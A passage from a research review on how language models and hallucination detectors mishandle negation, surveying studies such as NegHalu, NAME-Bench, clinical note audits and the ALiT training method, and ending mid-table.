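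Stating the fact in the prompt can itself cause errors. When Varshney and colleagues added web search results to prompts with false premises, LLaMA-2 made more errors. Asking the original question with the same added text shows whether the model picked up the fact. If it did and still repeats the answer when the question is negated, missing knowledge is no longer a plausible explanation. With the page in the prompt, the models that Kim and colleagues tested repeated between 31 and 71 percent of their correct answers under negation, depending on the model and the format.

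## How hallucination detectors and scores misread negated text

The sorting procedure above works only if the person or program marking the answers reads "not" correctly. Researchers can seldom mark thousands of answers by hand, so they use hallucination detectors, programs that judge whether a statement is true or agrees with its source. A detector may misread the negation in a true sentence such as "Madrid is not the largest city in Europe" and reject it, and the study then records a hallucination by a model that made no error. If this happens often, models that write more negations will appear to hallucinate more, and negation errors and hallucinations will look related even if the detector's mistakes are the only link between them.

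### Adding one "not" to a labelled statement

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* tests detectors on NegHalu, a dataset that pairs original statements with negated versions. The originals come from three collections that label each statement as hallucinated or faithful. HaluEval contains summaries, dialogue replies and answers to questions. BamBoo contains statements about research papers, and SelfCheckGPT-WikiBio contains sentences from biographies that GPT-3 wrote.

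The researchers told GPT-4o to insert one "not" into each statement so that the correct label flipped. The false answer "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen" became "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen", which is true. Adding "not" to a true statement that FC Bayern Munich play football made it false.

GPT-4o produced 6,257 such pairs. The researchers then ran the same model three times, at different levels of randomness, to check whether each rewrite was a proper negation and whether the new label was right. They kept only pairs that passed every check and balanced the labels in most of the test sets, which left 1,950 pairs. They read all of these by hand and corrected 27 that were nonsensical or factually wrong.

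Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B classified each statement as a hallucination or not. They did worse on the negated statements in 17 of 18 combinations of model and test set. The exception was Llama-2 on question answering, where it was close to guessing on both versions (48 and 50 percent). A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, whose results are reported separately, did worse on the negated statements in all six test sets.

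The figures for Llama-3-8B show how far accuracy fell. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated accuracy on the negated version for a model that ignored the "not". Such a model would give the same verdict on both versions, and the correct label always flips, so its accuracy would be 100 minus its accuracy on the original.

| Test set | Original statements (%) | Negated statements (%) | Negated, if the model ignored "not" (%) |
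|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 76.50 | 55.25 | 23.50 |
| Dialogue replies | 78.25 | 45.00 | 21.75 |
| Summaries | 66.00 | 51.75 | 34.00 |
| Biographies | 67.86 | 46.10 | 32.14 |

Half the statements in these sets are hallucinated, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Llama-3 scored close to that on the negated versions, which is much higher than it would have scored by ignoring the "not".

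### A "not" as a sign of falsehood

The published counts of correct verdicts on HaluEval show what the models did instead. If half of its 1,200 negated statements are true and half false, the models flagged them at these rates:

| Model | False negated statements flagged (%) | True negated statements not cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84 | 87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 94 |
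| Qwen3-4B | 78 | 94 |

(The second column may include a few responses that gave no usable verdict.)

None of the four models could tell true negated statements from false ones. They called most of both kinds hallucinated, treating the "not" as evidence that the statement was false. A model that repeats "Madrid", by contrast, gives the "not" too little weight. Reversing the four models' verdicts would not help, although it does help with truth probes that reverse under negation.

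The researchers describe the same bias with averages across the four models. On HaluEval, correct "hallucinated" verdicts rose by 21 percent under negation and correct "not hallucinated" verdicts fell by 75 percent. Those percentages are less certain than the table because the counts for the original statements, unlike those for the negated statements, do not match the accuracies the paper reports elsewhere.

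Some of the flagged sentences are strange answers. One question asked which male actor starred in *The Messenger*, and "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen" is true but doesn't answer it. A model could reasonably flag that answer, even if "hallucination" is the wrong word for the problem. But this can't explain the biography results, because the biographies weren't answers to questions. Llama-3 labeled 36 percent of the original biography sentences and 89 percent of the negated ones as hallucinated, and the correct figure was 50 percent for both.

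The researchers also measured the probability of the verdict's first word at each layer of the models and found that it developed in much the same way for original and negated statements. They take this as a sign that the models barely register the negation. This is weak evidence because the probability shows how confident a model is in whatever verdict it gives. A model that confidently said "yes" to one version and "no" to the other would produce the same pattern.

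### Attempted repairs

None of the fixes tried in the study solved the problem. With four worked examples in the prompt, balanced between original and negated statements, Llama-3 scored 73 percent on the original HaluEval statements and 51 percent on the negated ones. Asking Mistral to reason step by step raised its score from 52 to 70 percent on the originals, but only from 51 to 52 percent on the negated versions.

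The researchers then edited Llama-3's parameters to store negated versions of known facts. Using 1,000 general facts slightly improved performance on negated statements but worsened it on the original biographies. This approach was unlikely to help with HaluEval, where the prompt supplies the relevant facts, such as who starred in the film. The model needs to compare a sentence with that text, so more stored knowledge is of little use.

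NegHalu tested models of four to eight billion parameters, and ran Qwen3 with its extended reasoning switched off. GPT-4o both wrote the negated statements and did most of the checking, so any errors it tends to make with negation could have gone uncaught. Some of the text also reads like machine output. For example, one biography sentence says that an admiral did not become a baron in 1782, which nobody would write without a reason to think that he had. NegHalu is good evidence that small models judge negated sentences poorly, but it doesn't show how a current large model would do.

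### "No cars are visible"

The problem is easier to see in image captions, because people can check them against the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 mentions of objects from captions written by five models. Their benchmark, NAME-Bench, separates claims that an object is present from non-assertive mentions, which name an object without claiming that it is there, such as "cars" in "No cars are visible" and "people" in "a bench for people to sit on."

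GPT-4o classified each caption, without the image, by whether it described the object as present. The images came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object, so the researchers could check whether the object was really there. A caption counts as a hallucination only if it describes an absent object as present.

Suppose a model describes a photograph of an empty street and writes "no cars are visible". CHAIR, a widely used score from 2018, handles this caption in three steps:

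1. It finds the word "cars" and matches it to the category "car".
2. It looks up the annotations for the photograph and finds no car.
3. It counts the mention as a hallucination.

CHAIR checks whether the objects named in a caption are in the image, so it scores plain denials wrongly whether they are true or false. If a caption correctly says there are no cars in the street, CHAIR counts "cars" as an error. If there were a car, the caption would be false, but CHAIR would count "cars" as a correct mention.

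THRONE, a newer score, uses language models to judge whether a caption implies that an object, such as a car, is in the image. The right answer for "no cars are visible" is no, so the mention of cars should not count as a hallucination. Three small language models each answer three versions of the question, and the majority of the nine votes decides the result.

The table gives the percentage of mentions that each score wrongly counted as hallucinations.

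| Model that wrote the captions | Negated: CHAIR | Negated: THRONE | All non-assertive: CHAIR | All non-assertive: THRONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53 | 1 | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 14 | 49 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53 | 2 | 51 | 49 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68 | 0 | 54 | 52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 49 | 1 | 46 | 48 |

CHAIR's rate for negated mentions is below 100 percent, presumably because some captions negate an object that appears in the annotations or the human-written captions. For example, a caption might say "no other people" about a photograph of one person.

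THRONE, which asks a language model what the caption implies, raises almost no false alarms on negation, but it does no better than CHAIR on non-assertive mentions as a whole. It counts "a painting of a ship" as a claim that a ship is present more often than CHAIR does, and it counts more than half of hedged mentions such as "possibly a remote control". A stronger judge, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the overall false-alarm rate for the four newer captioning models to 41 percent and kept the rate for negation near zero. Explicit denial seems to be the easy case for a judge that reads the whole caption, which makes the models in the NegHalu study look worse. However, THRONE's judges only had to say what a caption implies, while NegHalu's also had to compare the implied meaning with the facts.

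### Detectors that look for the object

Many hallucination detectors use signals from inside the captioning model, such as its attention to the image when it writes an object's name, rather than the caption's meaning. Hsu and colleagues set the thresholds of twelve detectors so that each wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary mentions of objects that were present. At those thresholds, the detectors flagged between 14 and 80 percent of mentions that didn't assert that an object was present, depending on the detector and the captioning model.

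The range is even wider for negated mentions. SVAR, which measures attention to the image in the middle layers, flagged 97 to 100 percent of them, while a detector based only on the model's uncertainty about its next word flagged 4 to 7 percent. One likely reason for SVAR's result is that a model writing "cars" in "no cars are visible" has no car to attend to. SVAR correctly treats low attention as a sign that the object is absent, but it flags the mention anyway because it doesn't account for the "no".

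(The figures for negation rest on small samples. NAME-Bench has only 84 to 216 negated mentions per captioning model, and the researchers tested on about a third of them.)

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled mentions, and these can be retrained. Hsu and colleagues added non-assertive mentions to the training data as examples not to flag. For captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model, 20 examples cut the false-alarm rate of one detector, Lookback Lens, from 40 to 17 percent. About 100 examples cut the rate to between 4 and 6 percent for all five retrained detectors.

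With the newer captioning models, the detectors needed five to ten times as much retraining data to reach 5 to 10 percent, and they then missed more real hallucinations. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Lookback Lens caught 64 percent of hallucinations before retraining and 51 percent after retraining on the most data. The difference seems to come partly from how the newer models write, since most of it disappeared when the researchers fed LLaVA-1.5's captions to the other models.

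Negated mentions account for few of these false flags. Detectors retrained on other kinds of non-assertive mentions, but no negated ones, flagged only 2 to 8 percent of negated mentions. Hedges and descriptions of pictures were much harder. When the retraining data left out one of these kinds, the detectors for the newer models flagged 26 to 58 percent of mentions of that kind.

Retraining can't help detectors that have no training stage, such as SVAR. For these, a filter that first removes caption mentions it classifies as non-assertive cut false alarms from 14–57 percent to 2–19 percent. It also wrongly removed 2 to 4 percent of the newer models' real hallucinations.

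### A better score for fewer negations

If a metric counts denials as errors, a model can score better by making fewer denials. Suppose a model's captions contain 100 mentions of objects, of which 5 are hallucinations and 4 are correct denials such as "no cars are visible". CHAIR counts 9 errors in 100 mentions, or 9 percent. If developers train the model to leave out the denials, CHAIR counts 5 errors in 96 mentions, or 5.2 percent. The score falls by more than 40 percent, although the captions still contain 5 hallucinations.

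CHAIR counts non-assertive mentions of objects, such as denials, hedges and references to pictures, as hallucinations. This matters more as models improve. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 28 percent of its claims about objects, and non-assertive mentions made up only about 2 percent of the hallucinations CHAIR counted. The four newer models hallucinated in 6 to 9 percent of their claims and used more non-assertive language. Hsu and colleagues estimate that non-assertive mentions make up 28 to 37 percent of the hallucinations CHAIR counts for these models.

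Hsu and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not show that any existing method has benefited from it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) give direct evidence in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that other scores can be manipulated. They appended empty phrases to summaries, and several automatic checkers then gave the summaries higher scores. These gains were often larger than the gains made by models that were more accurate.

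### How "not" became a cue for "false"

The history of checkers that compare one text with another offers a plausible reason for the bias in NegHalu. Many of these checkers build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For two of the main datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers read a sentence and wrote three new ones, one for each label.

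The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to add "not". Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each word was associated with each label, using a log-ratio of the same form as Sun and colleagues' association measure, Ψ. For example, if a third of all the sentences workers wrote were contradictions, but 90 percent of those containing "nobody" were, the value for "nobody" and contradiction would be log(0.90/0.33), or about 1. They found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were among the strongest signs of a contradiction.

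A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, without the one it was to be judged against, picked the right label for 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have given about 35 percent. Negation was only one of the classifier's clues, and even the words that best predicted a label were not very frequent. Models that saw both sentences relied on such clues too. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93 percent on the SNLI items the simple classifier got right and 73 percent on the rest.

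The cue comes from how people wrote the data, so other ways of building a dataset can avoid it. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes sentences built from questions and their right and wrong answers. Negation words in that data no longer marked the sentences that didn't follow from the premise. Removing examples with the cue afterwards works less well. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly under the other two labels, making it a clue to those instead.

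FactCC, an early checker for summaries, may have learned a similar cue from automatically edited training data. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used rules to turn true sentences from news articles into false ones. Some rules swapped names, numbers or pronouns. The negation rule added "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb, or removed the negation if there was one. It turned "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta" into a false claim that snow wasn't predicted.

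The rule both adds and removes negations, but it adds more than it removes because most sentences have none. Suppose one source sentence in ten contains a negation. After the rule alters each sentence once, a tenth of the true claims contain a negation and nine tenths of the false ones do. With equal numbers of true and false claims, 90 percent of the claims containing a negation are false, and a checker can learn this pattern without using the article. The other rules dilute the pattern in FactCC's full training set, and Kryściński and colleagues did not test whether their checker had learned it.

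They also observed that real summarizers made negation errors less often than errors with names, numbers and pronouns. The artificial negations therefore trained the checker to detect a fairly rare mistake, and may have made it more likely to flag true negated sentences as errors.

Later papers used the method anyway. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) followed FactCC's set of alterations, including negation, to generate training examples. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality* (2024) used FactCC's altered sentences to test language models. A model could do rather well on such a test by labeling every sentence that contains "not" as factually inconsistent.

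### Do recent checkers still show it?

Some hallucination detectors and scores do misread negated text, although the evidence is less clean than it looks from the numbers. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 rewrite summaries without changing their meaning, then checked whether the scores changed. In one summary, an author "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day. In the rewrite, the author "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they ...". Rewrites of this kind often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval, two models trained specifically to check or score summaries. GPT-4o mini, which was simply prompted to rate consistency, was fairly robust.

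When the source text contradicted well-known facts, a prompted GPT-4o mini wrongly preferred a true summary that the source didn't support to a supported one in 3 percent of cases. The rate was 0.2 percent when the source was accurate.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found larger drops in scores on long documents. MiniCheck's average score for summaries of legal judgments fell from 0.84 to 0.40 when GPT-4o reworded the summaries using negations meant to preserve their meaning, and UniEval's fell from 0.82 to 0.39. Paraphrases, synonyms and simpler wording hardly changed either score.

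However, many of those negations were not equivalent to the original text. One original summary says that data-driven solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewritten version says that they do not, so a checker *should* lower its score. Mujahid and colleagues ran an inference model over the rewritten sentences, and it labelled 54 to 68 percent of the negated ones as contradictions of the original summary, against at most about 5 percent for any other kind of rewriting. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the whole summary keeps its meaning. Someone would have to read the summaries to check this, because the inference model's training data included MultiNLI, where negation is a clue to contradiction.

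Newer general-purpose models seem to handle negation better. *NegNLI-BR* (Westhelle and Moreira, 2026) tested recent open models on inference in Brazilian Portuguese, with some negations that changed the correct label and some that did not. Many of the models, including small ones, distinguished the two kinds well. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna judged answers to negated questions, and its judgments closely followed those of people. It assessed each of three criteria in a separate call so that one verdict could not influence another. Both tasks are easier than NegHalu's in one respect, because the model compares two short texts and does not have to decide whether a negated sentence is factually true.

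Small models and some specialised checkers are therefore known to be biased against sentences containing "not", but this bias is avoidable. None of these studies tests a current frontier model on NegHalu's statements, so a researcher who uses such a model as a judge should first try it on a few dozen true negated sentences. This takes little effort and checks the judge in the same way that paired scoring checks the model under test.

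### Clinical notes: counting negation separately

A single hallucination rate doesn't show how many of the errors involve negation. Medical researchers have a reason to count negation errors separately, because doctors' notes are full of negated statements such as "no fever" and "no known allergies".

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 medical consultations under 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47 percent) contained a hallucination.

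| Type of hallucination | Sentences | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | 43 |
| Negation | 56 | 30 |
| Contextual | 33 | 17 |
| Causality | 20 | 10 |

Asgari and colleagues found the negation errors the most worrying. These errors appeared mostly in the plan for the patient's care and contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Another clinician who reads only the note may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

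Their category may be broader than negation error as used so far, since it could also cover a note that denies chest pain the patient reported, where the model had no "not" to overlook. Counting dropped and added negations separately would reveal more about how models process negation, but even the combined figure shows that invented content accounted for fewer than half of the hallucinations.

Other medical taxonomies do not make this distinction. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucinations into seven categories, none of them for negation. A single category covers neglect, distortion and fabrication of the supplied context, so a dropped "not" and an invented symptom could count as the same error.

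Doctors need the information in the denials, so telling a model to write fewer negations would be a poor remedy. One of Asgari and colleagues' best prompts told GPT-4 to include all important negations. Compared with an earlier prompt, it reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. The researchers also changed several other instructions, including one about marking missing information as unknown, so the improvement may have little to do with negation.

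An automatic checker with NegHalu's bias would be close to useless on notes like these. Suppose a clinic's notes contain 1,000 negated sentences, 20 of them wrong. At the rates calculated above for Mistral, the checker would flag 19 of the 20 errors but also about 916 of the 980 correct sentences, so only 2 percent of its warnings would be justified.

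## Whether the two errors rise and fall together

A detector that mishandles "not" can make negation errors and hallucinations look related when they are not. Studies that score the two errors separately allow a better test. If the errors share a cause, whatever makes one more common should usually make the other more common too, and a fix for one should affect both. The evidence covers popularity, internal components, model size, longer reasoning and training that targets negation.

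### Popularity

Kim and colleagues found that models repeat an answer under negation more often when the answer is popular. Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations also increased with popularity, while unassociated ones decreased. Together, the two kinds of hallucination fell from 95 percent of LLaMA's answers for the least popular subjects to 48 percent for the most popular. Hallucinations therefore appear to move in the opposite direction to negation errors when all of them are counted, but in the same direction when only the associated kind is counted.

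The common-cause claim therefore has to be assessed separately for well-known and obscure subjects. A cause that grows with a subject's popularity can explain why a model answers "Madrid" to the negated question and gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, but not why it gives "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's.

Even the match between negation errors and associated hallucinations is weaker than it appears. A model can only make an associated hallucination if it draws on what it has stored about the subject, and it does that more often for famous people, whether its answer is right or wrong. Among correct answers and associated hallucinations combined, the hallucinations made up about 17 percent for the least popular subjects (1 out of 6) and 21 percent for the most popular (14 out of 66). Because of rounding, the first figure could be anywhere from 8 to 25 percent. Most of the growth in associated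 hallucinations may reflect more opportunities to make them.

That explanation works less well for negation errors, since Llama 3.1 8B got most of Kim and colleagues' original questions right. The increase was also concentrated among the answers with the most page views. Scores differed little up to the median of about 16,600 page views and rose more steeply beyond about 126,000.

The two studies also measure popularity differently, since Kim and colleagues ranked questions by the popularity of the answer and Cheang and colleagues by the popularity of the subject. A question about who a famous footballer's mother is has a popular subject but may have an obscure answer. A question about which country a small French village is in has an obscure subject and a popular answer. Many questions in the second study asked for a parent or spouse, so a question in its most popular group could easily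 belong in the least popular group of the first.

A proper comparison would use one set of questions, record both kinds of popularity, and ask each question with and without "not". It would also leave out the supporting page, so that both errors would come from recall.

### A shared route through the model

Errors with a shared internal cause should depend on the same components, and there is some sign that negation errors and factual hallucinations do. When a question contains "not", the last position of the prompt attends less to the subject, and less of the original answer reaches that position. *How Language Models Compute Negation* attributes the fragility of negation to this arrangement. The model has access to the "not", but must change factual recall at several stages for it to take effect.

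Cheang and colleagues' blocking experiments showed that associated hallucinations use the same route as correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, the overall size of the activations at the subject was also about the same for both, but it was about 5 percent smaller for unassociated hallucinations in layers 10 to 15.

Together, these results suggest that a strong flow of information from the subject can lead a model to answer "Madrid" despite a "not" and to give "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. This is an inference from separate experiments, since none of the studies cited here tests both errors in one model. The closest overlap is between Yoon and colleagues' study of negation in Llama 3.1 8B and Cheang and colleagues' study of hallucination in the slightly older LLaMA-3-8B.

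Even if both errors involve the same heads, that would be weak evidence of a shared *fault*, because correct answers use this route too. In the Madrid case, the route produces a fact that the model should have suppressed. In the Chicago case, it produces the wrong city, and suppressing that city would not produce "Honolulu". The model might abstain, or it might guess a city from the wording of the question, which would turn an associated hallucination into an unassociated one.

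To test whether the two errors share a fault, someone could find the heads that attend less to the subject under negation and weaken them on three sets of questions: negated questions, questions that produce associated hallucinations, and questions the model answers correctly. If they do, a small change should reduce both errors before it damages the correct answers. If the heads only carry whatever the model has stored, results on all three sets should change together. The test might show little, since removing what such heads contributed fixed few of the repeated answers in Gemma 3 12B.

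### Model size

In early tests, both errors got worse as models grew, which seemed to support a common cause. Zhang and colleagues built NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions, and tested four model families on it. Larger models did worse in three of the families with a plain prompt, but better in all four when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

Their split between knowing the answer and noticing the negation explains how both results are possible. With p as the chance that the model gets the original question right and q as the chance that it switches its answer under negation, the simplified formula given earlier can be rearranged:

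accuracy on negated questions = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

Greater knowledge raises the model's accuracy on negated questions when 2q − 1 is positive, meaning the model switches more than half the time, and lowers it when the model switches less than half the time. At q = 0.9, for example, improving p from 0.6 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 58 to 82 percent. In the earlier example, with q = 0.2, the same improvement lowered accuracy.

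The larger models could answer more questions correctly but still gave the same answers when the questions were negated, so they had not become worse at negation. With stronger prompts, models began to answer a question and its negation differently at a smaller size. So did GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further on human preferences.

The decline was probably steeper than it would be on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues drew the 100 questions for their main tests from a group of 944 that larger models answered clearly better than smaller ones in their original form. This selection exaggerates the effect of growing knowledge, but it would not cause a decline in a model that handled "not" well.

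Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, found a similar decline without negation. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the 175-billion-parameter version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The best model tested answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant.

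Part of this decline may come from the scoring, which counts evasive or irrelevant answers as truthful. Small models gave more uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse when they rated fixed true and false answers, so evasiveness can't explain all of it. The researchers also selected 437 of the questions by removing candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. That filter could make the largest GPT-3 look worse than its smaller versions, but it explains less about the decline in the other model families.

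Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high probability given the training text. They expected larger models to produce more of these because larger models learn the text better. They also expected larger models to make fewer of the errors that come from learning it badly, such as mistakes in multiplication. Different kinds of hallucination may therefore change differently as models grow. An imitative falsehood is much more like an associated hallucination, or accurate recall of something false, than like an invented birthplace.

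Performance fell with model size on both NeQA and *TruthfulQA* because the larger model had learned an answer more firmly and gave it where it was wrong. The learned answer was true in NeQA but false in *TruthfulQA*. Teaching a model that breaking a mirror doesn't cause bad luck would remove that error on *TruthfulQA*, but teaching a model more facts would make the NeQA error more common.

Newer models no longer show the early pattern for negation. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 1.5 to 123 billion parameters on judging, in four languages, whether one sentence follows from another. The gap in accuracy between sentences with and without a negated verb usually narrowed as models grew, with two exceptions among the medium-sized ones. Even the large models had trouble with sentences based on short image captions, which required common sense more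 than stated facts.

This agrees with the earlier results for larger Llama and Gemma models, although GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the largest Gemma. The studies discussed here did not run these negation tests on stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

For hallucination, size and general ability are poor guides. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. They define the hallucination rate as

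wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26 percent.

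Models know far more now. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12 percent of the questions wrong. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49 percent of the original set. But Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to roughly 57 percent of the questions it does not get right, which is its hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, at 8 percent.

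Both errors have become less common in absolute terms over time, but so have most errors, so this is weak evidence of a common cause. A model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill, but whether it guesses when it reaches a gap depends on something else. We can't predict how a model will handle negation from either its knowledge or its tendency to guess.

### Longer reasoning

The two errors differ most sharply in how reasoning affects them. Longer reasoning greatly reduced repeated answers in the Qwen model that Kim and colleagues trained, but training models to reason has often made hallucination worse.

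In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) compared both models with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| Model | PersonQA correct (%) | PersonQA hallucinated (%) | SimpleQA correct (%) | SimpleQA hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 47 | 44 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 49 | 51 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 20 | 79 |

All three are reasoning models, so the table does not compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and the PersonQA figures fit that. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for o3. Correct answers rose by 12 points and hallucinated ones by 17. The smaller o4-mini also contains less factual knowledge.

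Broader comparisons give similar results. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) covers twelve models on three benchmarks and reports markedly more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of reasoning. In the errors that its researchers checked by hand, the most common source was a mistake in an intermediate step, followed by a final answer that did not match sound reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) also warns that a long trace can add unsupported claims and build on early mistakes.

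But more recent models show that reasoning and factual accuracy can improve together. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5 percent of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking were wrong. The rate was 9.6 percent for gpt-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, and 12.7 percent for o3. The thinking model also made more correct claims per response than gpt-5-main (7.2 against 5.9), so it didn't get its lower rate by saying less. However, these models could search the web, so they could look up facts they might otherwise have invented, such as Brenda Johnston's birthplace.

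The extra hallucination seems to come more from how developers train reasoning models than from the length of the reasoning itself. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports higher hallucination rates for reasoning models than for others, but giving a model more room to reason did not raise the rate. GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium setting than at its low one. (At the medium and high settings it often ran past the length limit, which makes the comparison less clean.)

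Training could do this by rewarding a model for facts it has made up. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models of several sizes and families became substantially more likely to repeat a false fact after they had generated it and received a reward during training, especially if the fact came from a harder training question. The models also became less likely to abstain, by 7.23 percent on average.

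This finding complicates the division between the two kinds of hallucination, because an unassociated hallucination could become an associated one. A model might first produce a false answer with little basis in what it has learned, be rewarded for it, and later recall it as though it were a stored fact. However, the researchers did not sort the answers into the two kinds.

The effect of reasoning training on hallucination may depend on which training stages a developer uses. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes evidence that reinforcement learning or training on examples tends to increase hallucination when used alone, while a full sequence that combines them can reduce it. The survey leaves open whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially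 fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged an error. The improvement was particularly large at very low reasoning settings, so longer thinking can't be the main reason for it.

These results count against the idea that both errors come from one missing check. Longer reasoning lets a model write down "Madrid" and compare it with the question, but rereading the question does not reveal a gap in the model's knowledge. Reasoning models can sometimes detect such a gap when asked whether something exists. In *PhantomBench*, they were more likely than other models to abstain on these questions, but they failed substantially more often on the other types of prompt.

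Kim and colleagues found another sign that criticizing a candidate answer helps with negation. When they had ChatGPT, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku debate their answers, the negation blindness score on yes/no questions fell to 6, compared with 31 to 50 for the models on their own. A majority vote without debate gave 38. Voting doesn't help much when most of the models make the same mistake. On free answers, though, the debate scored 26, no better than Claude alone.

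The contrast between negation and hallucination still rests on models that were trained differently. The negation result comes from one small model, while the hallucination results come mostly from much larger training efforts. The negation test also gave the model a page containing the answer, so it cannot show whether the trained Qwen model fabricated more without one. Asking both versions of that model about obscure people, and allowing them to abstain, would show whether the same training reduced one error and increased the other.

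### Repairing negation with ALiT

The most direct way to test whether the two errors share a cause is to repair one and measure the other. Yoon and colleagues come close to this with a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). They found that "not" usually shifts a model's preferences in the right direction but too weakly, so ALiT trains the model to make a larger shift. It works on logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities.

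1. A frozen copy of the model reads the original question and the negated one. The researchers record its logits at the first token of the answer.
2. They subtract the first set of logits from the second. The difference is the model's own response to the "not".
3. They multiply this difference by a number β, which is at least 1, and add it back to the original logits.
4. They choose the smallest β that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by a required margin. The margin is a fixed fraction α of m, the lead that the original answer had over its closest rival on the original question.
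5. They train the model to match the resulting probabilities on negated questions. A second term in the training objective penalizes any change in its predictions on the original questions.

In symbols, the target is

target = logits(original) + β × [logits(negated) − logits(original)]

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 2 on the original question, so m is 8. Adding "not" lowers "Madrid" by 3 to 7 and raises "Paris" by 3 to 5, so the model still answers "Madrid". If α is 0.25, "Paris" has to lead by 2. The smallest β that works is 5/3, which gives target scores of 5 for "Madrid" and 7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 6, the same shift would have put "Paris" ahead by 2, more than the required 1, so β would stay at 1.

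The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from PopQA. On new PopQA questions, its answer change rate rose from 58.1 to 96.6 percent, while its accuracy on the original questions barely changed, from 21.9 to 22.1 percent. On the five other benchmarks, the change rate rose from 46.9 to 85.0 percent, and accuracy on the original questions again barely changed. Its average score on four general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell from 78.0 to 77.7.

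A high change rate alone would not have been impressive, as the comparison with three standard training methods on PopQA shows:

| Method | Answer changed (%) | New answer of the right kind (%) | Variety of answers (%) | Original questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58 | 100 | 91 | 22 |
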